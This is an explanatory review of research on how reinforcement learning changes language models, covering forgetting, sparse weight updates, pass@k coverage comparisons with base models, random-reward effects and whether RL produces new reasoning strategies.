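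Later work suggests that the size of the change only partly explains how much a model forgets. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared SFT with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects the learner's own samples. The two methods changed the model's outputs by almost exactly the same amount, but the SFT model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model 95%. A model trained with RL changed by a similar amount and forgot almost nothing, although its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose only from 44.8% to 47.2%. The paper measured change with a statistic other than KL, so its results do not directly contradict those of Shenfeld and colleagues.

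*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives one reason SFT can do damage even when every example is correct. SFT also teaches the style of the examples, and in the paper's simple mathematical model, learning that style shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

It is less clear how well RL protects old skills over a series of tasks. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on one task after another and found little forgetting with on-policy RL, but a lot when SFT replaced it. Removing any of the recipe's other main ingredients also caused severe forgetting, so RL alone was not enough. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO's usual KL penalty covers only prompts from the current task. To limit forgetting on an old task, developers would have to keep the policy close to its earlier behavior on that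 task's prompts, which is impractical in large-scale training because of the computation required and data privacy concerns.

Forgetting can also ruin a training run on a single task. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Video PreTraining, a 2022 project in which OpenAI trained an agent to imitate people playing Minecraft and then improved it with RL. During RL, this agent, too, learned from its own behaviour. Without a KL penalty, it made progress at first and then collapsed, which the developers attributed to its forgetting skills learned from human play.

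### How much a score can teach

A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information per episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because a more predictable result provides less information. The formula does not depend on the length of the episode, so an episode of 10,000 tokens yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and one of a million tokens at most 0.000001.

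Toby Ord compares this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, but context makes most tokens fairly predictable, so he estimates that each one gives the model about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. That is 30,000 times as much per token as a 10,000-token RL episode can provide. Overall, he estimates that RL reduces what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

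Olmo 3's RL training used 105,000 prompts. If the model gave eight responses to each prompt and each response was scored pass or fail, the scores would contain at most 840,000 bits, or about 105 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, its 6 trillion pretraining tokens would supply about 18 trillion bits, over 20 million times as much.

Ord describes these figures as upper limits. A model may not absorb all the information available in pretraining, and scores for partial success could raise the limit for RL. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters. His best guess is that RL can still make a model highly skilled in the areas it covers, but does little for the many others.

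A few bits can also change behaviour a great deal if the model already has the concepts it needs. Choosing one strategy from a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits, or 13.8 nats, the same amount needed to make a one-in-a-million response nearly certain. Twenty episodes that each supplied one full bit could in principle be enough. Explaining the same strategy to a model that knew none of its parts would take far more bits. The sign error in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case, since it reversed the direction of learning with no additional information from the raters.

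The ceiling on information limits how much a policy can learn about what earns reward, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the pretrained model. Chance can also move the policy, for example when training reinforces an opening phrase that happened to appear in several successful responses. This might add several nats to the distance without reflecting anything about the task.

RL also seems to need to adjust very few numbers. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, which found that LoRA could match full RL training even at its smallest size. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the smallest addition has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

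RL can still change a model's abilities a lot despite these limits. *PivotRL* (2026) reports that an RL stage raised Nemotron-3-Super's solve rate on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, from 12.9% to 61.3%.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. RL left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, whereas SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The RL group included models trained with DPO and similar methods. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to RL, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

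The changes were spread over nearly every layer. In two cases, the researchers repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were almost the same as the originals and scored as well or slightly better.

The source of the training data mattered more than the algorithm. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run lowered the unchanged share only from 69.8% to 68.8%. Training a model on its own samples thus appears to limit how far its weights move, as well as its probabilities.

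However, many weights appear unchanged largely because of rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives a typical RL learning rate of 0.000001, which is 100 to 1,000 times smaller than in pretraining. At that rate, the weight would need roughly 40 full-size steps in the same direction. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with more precise numbers, the models performed just as well and the unchanged weights disappeared. RL had been changing almost every weight, but mostly by too little for bfloat16 to record.

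Zhu and colleagues replaced the earlier fixed tolerance with a test for changed weights that was suited to the rounding. RL still left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for SFT. The lowest RL figures, 38% and 36%, came from two ProRL models, which had unusually long training. The first version ran for more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and puzzles. In three other RL models that began from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, 46% to 54% of the weights were unchanged. Longer training may have reduced the unchanged share, although the broader mix of tasks could also explain the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues also saw the share fall during one run, but it levelled off at around 80%.

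### Which directions change

Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ranked by how strongly each one affects the output. Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely changed the strongest patterns from pretraining, while SFT rotated them and changed their strengths. RL's visible changes also tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to those patterns. The strongest patterns stayed stable even in the long ProRL run and in models trained with RL to search the web or use tools.

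Different RL runs tended to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point on different data. Of the weights in one block of layers that at least one of two runs had changed, both runs had changed about 58% on average, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. To find out why, they rewrote some layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in different internal coordinates without changing the model's outputs. The overlap between runs fell to the chance level in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. So the structure left by pretraining helps determine which weights RL changes.

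The same experiment shows why distance in weights is a poor guide to behaviour. Changing the coordinates alters a great many weights without changing any outputs. Changing a small share of a large model's weights can also change its behaviour a lot. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, so the 14% that changed amount to about 94 billion, and those changes turned a base model into one that reasons at length. Sparse updates are consistent with RL reusing what pretraining built, but they don't establish it, because we can't tell from sparsity what the changed weights do.

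### What carries over inside the model

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the internal states of base models and their post-trained versions, mainly from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. To find where a model represents a fact, they gave it a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced its internal state at a single point with the state from a true statement. If the model's output moved from "false" towards "true", that point helped to represent the fact. In the Llama models, the maps of these points before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher. States copied from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training had kept the base model's representations of facts and added new ones.

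The models' internal representation of truth also persisted through post-training. The researchers computed a "truth direction" by subtracting the average internal state for false statements from the average for true ones. A classifier built from the base Llama model's direction classified statements from the post-trained models' internal states about as accurately as one built from their own directions, with differences of less than 4 percentage points.

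Refusal was different. The final Llama model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its internal states cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut it to 95%. Removing the direction from an SFT version of the same base model cut it to 36%, so fine-tuning without any RL can produce much of the new direction. The drop to 1% also shows that a small change can redirect behaviour, since removing one direction out of thousands stopped almost all refusals.

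Du and colleagues could not isolate the effect of RL, but Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment separated it from the effect of SFT. They gave their models random Wikipedia paragraphs and checked whether paragraphs that were close together in the starting model's internal states stayed close together after training. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the starting model, the RL-trained model scored 0.94 and the SFT-trained model scored 0.56, although the two had similar accuracy on the new task.

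Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, tracked changes in attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same collection of mathematics problems with either SFT or GRPO, and every 100 steps identified the heads that contributed most to solving competition problems. SFT brought many additional heads into use and kept most of them. GRPO brought in fewer, and their number rose and fell with the reward, a pattern consistent with training adding heads and then dropping those that did not help.

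Park and colleagues' evidence that the new heads matter is mixed. Switching off several of them in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 26.6%, but in the 7-billion-parameter version the score rose from 40% to 53.3%. The exam has 30 problems, so the scores changed by one problem and four problems. The term "emergent" also overstates how new these heads are, since all of them existed in the base model. Park and colleagues count a head as emergent when it enters the set of most influential connections after training, so a head that was already useful but just below that cutoff would look new after a small increase in its influence.

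## Evidence that RL mostly reweights what the base model can do

RL leaves much of a base model's internal structure in place, but the trained model might still solve problems that the base model could not. To test this, researchers give both models many attempts at the same problems. The RL-trained model usually solves more problems when each model gets one attempt, but the base model often catches up or overtakes it when they get hundreds. Many researchers conclude that RL mainly reweights the base model's responses, making some more likely and others less likely, and adds few new ones.

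### How pass@k curves cross

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 0.05 and its pass@128 is about 0.999. After RL, the model solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 0.45, but its pass@k cannot exceed 0.5. The base model's pass@k overtakes the RL model's at k = 14.

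In practice, researchers draw n responses to each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k responses would include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of eight responses are correct, 15 of the 70 possible selections of four contain no correct response, so the estimate of pass@4 is 0.79. When k equals n, the problem counts as solved if at least one response is correct. A problem that the model solves once in 128 attempts on average would then count as solved in about 63% of experiments with 128 samples. Chance therefore matters most at the right-hand end of the curve, which is the part used in the argument about coverage.

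### Base models that overtake their RL-trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the comparison that started the debate. For mathematics, they compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models, each with a version that the SimpleRL project had trained using GRPO and a reward for correct answers only. They also tested two stronger RL models, DAPO and Oat-Zero. For programming and for geometry problems with pictures, they used models that had already gone through other post-training before RL, so those results measure how far RL moved an assistant or a distilled model rather than a base model.

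Both models in each pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples to help the base model, and could usually write up to 16,384 tokens. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and drew each token from the smallest set of top candidates that held 95% of the probability. These settings exclude very unlikely tokens, so the results describe what the models write in ordinary use, not everything to which they assign some probability.

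The RL models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 percentage points, or roughly 24 problems, at k = 128. DAPO and Oat-Zero began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but eventually fell behind. The programming and picture tasks showed the same pattern.

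Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one batch of programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

To test whether the choice of algorithm mattered, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH with each of six RL algorithms, including GRPO, DAPO and the older PPO, without a KL penalty. On 821 new problems from the same collection, all six raised pass@1 from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. Pass@256 after training was between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. The trained models' pass@1 therefore remained more than 40 points below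 the base model's pass@256, a gap the researchers interpret as room for further improvement through RL.

They ran GRPO for longer and recorded what happened along the way:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

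By step 150, the model had gained 15 of its eventual 18 points on new problems and had lost less than one point of coverage. Over the next 300 steps, it gained 16 points on its training problems but only 3 on new ones, and it lost more than 4 points of coverage. Much of the loss of coverage came from continuing to train on the same 2,000 problems after the model had made most of its gains on new ones.

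The paper's summary that base models consistently overtake RL models is too strong for these figures. Models trained with three of the six algorithms scored slightly higher than the base model on new problems at k = 256. All six did on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the base model scored 96.2% and the trained models scored between 96.4% and 97.4%. These differences are tiny, which fits better with RL barely changing the model's coverage than with RL removing a large part of it.

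Loss of randomness explains only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied, token by token, as the base model's. This improved the RL model's pass@k slightly, but it stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising even for such a weak penalty.

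### Whether the base model would have written the same reasoning

To test whether RL models also solve problems in the same way as their base models, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token, which is low when the model predicts a text well. They chose two AIME 2024 problems at random and collected 16 responses to each from the 7-billion-parameter base model and its RL version. The base model's perplexity on the RL responses was similar to its lowest perplexities on its own responses. RL had apparently trained the model to write the kind of text that the base model was already most likely to produce.

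Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is a weak test of whether the base model would produce a response. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one choice that the base model makes with a probability of 1 in 10,000. That choice makes the base model 10,000 times less likely to write the solution but raises the perplexity by less than 1%. The Qwen team's token-swapping experiment suggests that such choices matter.

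Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's responses, had a different effect. After SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored well above its base version at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns while RL cannot. However, the small model was trained on solutions that a much larger model had already found. DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning also comes partly from RL, so a style that RL made common in one model can still extend the coverage of another.

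### Solutions that never appear in training

The theoretical case for reweighting is that on-policy RL learns from the model's own samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems most in need of new reasoning are the ones on which no sampled response succeeds.

This argument is about practice and does not prove that expansion is impossible, because a correct response nearly always has some probability, however small. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore call a question accessible if the model's chance of answering it correctly exceeds a small threshold. They estimate this by sampling a fixed number of responses and checking whether any is correct.

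A test with more attempts can detect smaller success rates. If 256 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, with 95% confidence. After 8,192 failures, the limit is about 0.04%. Solutions this rare can still appear during training, because it also makes many attempts. A solution with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 0.8% chance of appearing among eight responses, but a 55% chance of appearing at least once if training samples eight responses on each of 100 visits to the problem. Training on related problems may also raise that probability between visits.

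Wu and colleagues compared eight RL-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming, logic, factual questions and problems that include pictures, using up to 16,384 attempts per question. They counted a question as a loss if only the starting model answered it correctly, and as a gain if only the RL model did. Losses exceeded gains for every model. The second version of ProRL had 175 losses and 48 gains out of 3,404 questions. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model had 23 losses and 8 gains out of 2,950. OLMo-2, the smallest model at 1 billion parameters, changed on the largest share of questions, with 104 losses and 83 gains out of 1,547. Some of these changes must be luck, because a model that answers a question correctly once in several thousand attempts can succeed in one test and fail in the next. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

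RL preserved most of what the starting models could do and often made it far more reliable. On a set of difficult graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL's starting model succeeded in 12% of single attempts and ProRL in 96%, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and ProRL 30%. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so these results are also weak evidence of how far RL moves a model from its pretrained imitation of human text.

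In a more controlled comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single set of mathematics problems with either SFT or DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO solved 41% of problems with one attempt and SFT solved 36%. With 256 attempts, SFT solved 67%, the base model 63% and DAPO 55%. SFT matched or increased the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four and increased it on the two most recent AIME exams. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT made a model forget more than RL did, so RL seems able to spare unrelated skills that SFT can damage, even when RL narrows coverage of the trained task and SFT widens it.

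The narrowing appears in the final answers more than in the wording. ProRL's average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, while the entropy of its answers, a measure of how widely they are spread, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. But the average entropy of its individual tokens rose from 0.44 to 0.52, which means its wording became less predictable at each step.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes lost coverage to the policy committing to an approach too early. On a problem the model usually gets wrong, a few samples may not include the rare correct approach, and training can then concentrate the policy on a wrong one. The paper suggests sharpening the policy on easy problems and preserving its variety on problems near the limit of the model's ability.

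Some evidence on standard RLVR suggests that the boundary of what a model can solve is not fixed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them after each pass through the training data. Some became solvable, both among problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark, although losses on other problems increasingly cancelled out the gains. Another run updated the model only on prompts where all eight responses had failed, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks still rose above the base model's. Those prompts offered no correct response to reinforce. But making failures less likely shifts probability onto other responses, some of which may be correct, and the support argument leaves out this effect.

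### Formats and habits from pretraining

Researchers usually cannot tell whether a base model learned a behaviour in pretraining, because developers rarely publish their training data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open mathematical texts and three collections of worked problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 gave solutions in two different styles of computer code, and OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary prose. The researchers then applied RL with GSM8K problems and tracked which formats the models used.

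The smaller model, trained on all three collections, switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's code during the first pass through the RL problems, when its accuracy also rose fastest. Its pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. When the researchers raised the KL penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, the model kept some prose solutions, its pass@64 held steady and its pass@1 was about the same. The stronger penalty preserved variety, unlike the very weak one in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

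RL did not always amplify the base model's most common format or its most accurate one, so knowing what a base model writes most often is not enough to predict what RL will amplify. In one mixture, 62% of the small model's solutions initially followed OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% followed TinyGSM, but the model converged on TinyGSM's format during RL. After the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares were similar and solutions in TinyGSM's format were still more accurate, yet the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1's format and its final accuracy was lower. The 1-billion-parameter model, given all three collections, moved to prose, which had been its rarest format.

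In these experiments, RL moved the models towards machine-written parts of their pretraining data. GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions in TinyGSM, and other language models wrote those in the OpenMathInstruct collections. Qwen, the model family that researchers use most often in RL studies, was also pretrained on synthetic mathematics and code, which Alibaba has not disclosed. RL could move such a base model away from human writing while staying entirely within what it already writes, by favouring the machine-written share of its training text.

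Formats are also easier to trace than reasoning, and some gains went beyond format. After RL on GSM8K's school math problems, the larger models improved on the harder MATH-500 benchmark, one of them from 33.4% to 43.6%. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, Zhao and colleagues found little or no improvement in pass@1 but some in pass@64, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

RL may amplify habits of reasoning as it does formats. *Cognitive behaviors that enable self-improving reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025), which Zhao and colleagues cite, reports that some models improved substantially under RL while others stagnated. It links the difference to habits that a model needs before RL can build on them. Yue and colleagues found that their base model sometimes checked its own work. In one correct solution to an AIME problem, it arrived at a negative number of residents, noted that this was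 impossible, and tried again. RL would only have to make that habit more frequent. That could still matter, because a model that checks every answer can solve long problems that one occasional check would not help with.

### Better sampling from an untrained model

If RL only concentrates probability on good responses that a base model already writes, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve much the same result. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing from a power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each complete response to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. The method doesn't check whether answers are correct. They report single-attempt accuracy about as high as that of a leading RL method, and sometimes higher, without any further training.

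The power distribution differs from low-temperature sampling, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a response can open in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 60% and leads to ten equally likely continuations, so each full response has a probability of 6%. The second has a probability of 40% and always continues the same way. Sharpening only the choice of opening, with a power of 4, gives the first opening a probability of 84%. Applying the same power to whole responses gives the second more than 99%. As *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains, the method favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over those that lead to many mediocre ones.

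There are too many possible responses to list, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. The method repeatedly rewrites part of a response and keeps or rejects the new version based on how likely each version is. This takes far more computation per answer than ordinary sampling.

KL-penalised RL would also have the power distribution as its optimal policy if the reward were the log of the base model's own probability for a response. With β = 1/3, that policy would raise every probability to the fourth power and then rescale. Sampling from the power distribution therefore works only where the base model's most likely reasoning tends to be right. In the earlier example, where the base model gave answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, a power of 4 would raise A to 97%, cut B to 3% and nearly eliminate C. If B and C are correct and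 A is wrong, this makes the model worse. A checker, by contrast, can reward an answer that the base model rarely gives.

A later test was less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Base with a power of 4. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it scored 13.75%, compared with 9.58% for ordinary sampling and 13.33% for greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. On 90 problems from the three previous years, it scored 10%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly below greedy decoding. Across the AIME problems, the share of responses that never reached an answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. All runs had a limit of 8,192 tokens. The model was also small, and larger models might do better. Still, the result weakens the general claim that better sampling can draw RL's gains from the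 base model.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that RL raised the scores of Qwen models on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers (as recounted by Clay and colleagues). Training also made Qwen2.5-Math reason in code more often. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. Other model families, such as OLMo 2, did not show the same gains.

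Clay and colleagues suspected that the choice of prompts mattered too. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, using either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 ordinary chatbot requests. Training on the mathematics problems improved the model's scores on MATH and AMC, two sets of competition problems, while the chatbot requests hardly improved its MATH score and lowered its AMC score.

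Their explanation is that responses the base model already favours are sampled more often and so receive more of the accidental rewards. If training repeats a few prompts on a subject where the favoured responses are mostly correct, accuracy rises. This cannot be the full explanation, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so a common response should be penalised by chance as often as it is rewarded. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the mathematics set was narrower in subject and 100 times smaller, so its prompts were repeated far more often.

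Random rewards harmed a different model, a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3. When Clay and colleagues trained it with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps, while general knowledge fell by only about 3 points and instruction following by about 2. Its outputs became slightly more predictable, whereas Qwen's had stayed about as predictable as before. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three abilities collapsed.

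Training with random rewards shows that some published gains on Qwen models could have occurred without the reward teaching the model anything. This is a good reason to repeat such experiments on other model families, but it does not show that correct rewards work the same way. In the film-quotation experiment, a correct reward made a rare output almost certain, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

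### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve about 64% of the problems under pass@1024. Language models do not guess at random, but lucky answers could still account for part of a base model's lead at large k.

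Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one response has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. They used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge the solutions and checked its reliability manually. They then compared the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model with its base model, using up to 1,024 attempts. The base model caught up with the RL model when only the answer had to be correct, but the RL model stayed ahead at every number of attempts when the reasoning also had to be correct.

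They also prove that rewarding correct answers reinforces correct reasoning on average, as long as correct reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to reach the right answer. Suppose 20% of the model's responses reason correctly, and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. The average score is then 0.26. Under GRPO, responses with correct reasoning receive an average advantage of +1.46, and those with faulty reasoning receive −0.36. Training can still reinforce individual responses with faulty reasoning, because one that happens to reach the right answer receives the same advantage, +1.69, as a response with correct reasoning that does.

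The theorem is compatible with reweighting, since it concerns making correct reasoning more common, whether or not the base model could already produce it. The measured gap is stronger evidence against reweighting, because it implies that on some problems the base model never produced a sound solution in 1,024 attempts. The strength of that evidence depends on the judge. A judge that occasionally passed faulty reasoning would inflate scores at large k, just as lucky answers do, and a judge biased toward fully written-out reasoning could mark down a base model that skips steps.

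Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the models' reasoning on problems that they solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model and the RL model each solved 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them, and the RL model did so for 23. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found sound reasoning for five of the six hard problems they could judge for the base model, and for four of six for the RL model. These samples are too small to rule out the larger effect that Wen and colleagues report. The programming results support the original finding better, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck and the curves crossed there as well. Most likely, lucky answers exaggerate base models' coverage in mathematics but do not explain the whole pattern.

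### Small benchmarks and short runs

Many of these comparisons depend on very few problems. Wu and colleagues report that, with 8,192 attempts, ProRL's starting model reached 93.3% on AIME 2024 and ProRL reached 83.3%, a difference of three problems.

Verma ran a similar test for about three dollars. He used 30 mathematics problems to compare Qwen3-14B with a version he had trained with RL for 200 steps. RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and pass@4 to pass@16 by about 4.8 points. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 20 problems and the RL model solved 19. The RL model solved none of the ten problems that the starting model had failed, and it failed one that the starting model had solved. Verma concluded that more training would only further sharpen the model's existing abilities, and he cancelled a longer run.

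He considers the result decisive for his own system but not a universal rule. He notes that 30 problems are too few for a precise estimate and that he did not test the ProRL recipe. A difference of one problem could easily reverse if he repeated the test, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. The failure on all ten unsolved problems is more informative, although it too comes from a single short run.

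The larger studies have similar limits. The mathematics and programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had at most 32 billion parameters, the researchers' own training runs stopped at 450 steps, and every task allowed a single response with no chance to act on feedback. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was far larger and trained for far longer. Yue and colleagues leave open whether RL on a larger scale would overtake the base model, and suggest that better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might help. Other researchers have since reported wider coverage from longer training and from curricula, and *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports it from training models to use tools.

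## Evidence that RL can produce new strategies

RL-trained models sometimes solve problems that their starting models fail to solve in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Whether such a solution counts as a new strategy depends on what "new" means and how much researchers know about what the starting model had learned.

### Three meanings of "new"

In the strictest sense, a strategy is new only if the base model could never have produced it. Sampling cannot establish this, because a language model assigns some probability to nearly every text, and any finite number of failures is consistent with a very small probability. The standard is also too strict to be useful, because even a network with random weights assigns a tiny probability to every mathematical proof, which would mean that pretraining teaches nothing new.

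Under a more practical definition, a strategy is new if the base model produces it too rarely to be found by sampling. Pass@k at large k tests for this, though a strategy that looks new after 256 attempts may not look new after 100,000.

A strategy can also be a new combination of familiar steps. Most new proofs, for example, combine known results and techniques. To show that a model has invented a combination, researchers need to know which combinations appeared in its training text, and they don't know this for most language models.

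### Reliable steps and long solutions

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. It would need about 170,000 attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is only 0.6%. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the chance of getting all ten right rises to 0.9^10, or about 35%, and three attempts will usually be enough.

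None of the steps is new, and RL has only made the model choose correctly more often, but the model can now solve a problem it could almost never solve before. Whether this counts as reweighting or expansion depends on whether one looks at single steps or whole solutions. The change in probability is also substantial. Raising a success rate from 30% to 90% takes at least 0.79 nats of KL divergence, so improving all ten steps takes at least 7.9 nats.

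The model could hardly learn this through RL on the ten-step problem itself, because a group of eight responses would have about a 1 in 21,000 chance of including a correct one. On a two-step problem, the chance would be 53%. The model would therefore have to get better at the individual steps on shorter problems first.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether practice on single operations is enough for a model to solve problems that combine several. They invented four symbolic systems that were unlikely to appear in any training text. In one, the model had to add journeys along a line, with distances written in base 7 using letters for digits. A traveller who goes forward "ad" (3) and then back "ef" (33) ends up "ec" (30) behind the start. The researchers trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families for 100 steps of GRPO on problems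 with a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five.

The starting models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After RL, the models solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight. Their average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%. Success rates on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps (0.69 to 0.96).

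Some of those problems were very hard rather than impossible. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. It has a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts, but only an 8% chance of failing all of 1,024. The average training reward also started near zero and rose sharply, so part of the gain may come from learning an unfamiliar notation or answer format.

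The same arithmetic can make problems unsolvable. If nine steps stay at 90% and one falls to 9%, the chance of solving the ten-step problem drops from 35% to 3.5%. Wang and colleagues found that after RL, their Llama and Gemma models were worse at some operations they had already mastered, while Qwen lost little. The product rule can therefore explain both the gains and losses in coverage that researchers report after RL.

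### Combining functions that a model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach models to combine functions they have already learned in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), they first trained a model on individual functions and withheld the combinations. For example, if f reverses a string and g deletes its first letter, the model would see examples of each but never of one applied to the other's output. With RL, models learned to compose the functions and carried this ability over to new settings.

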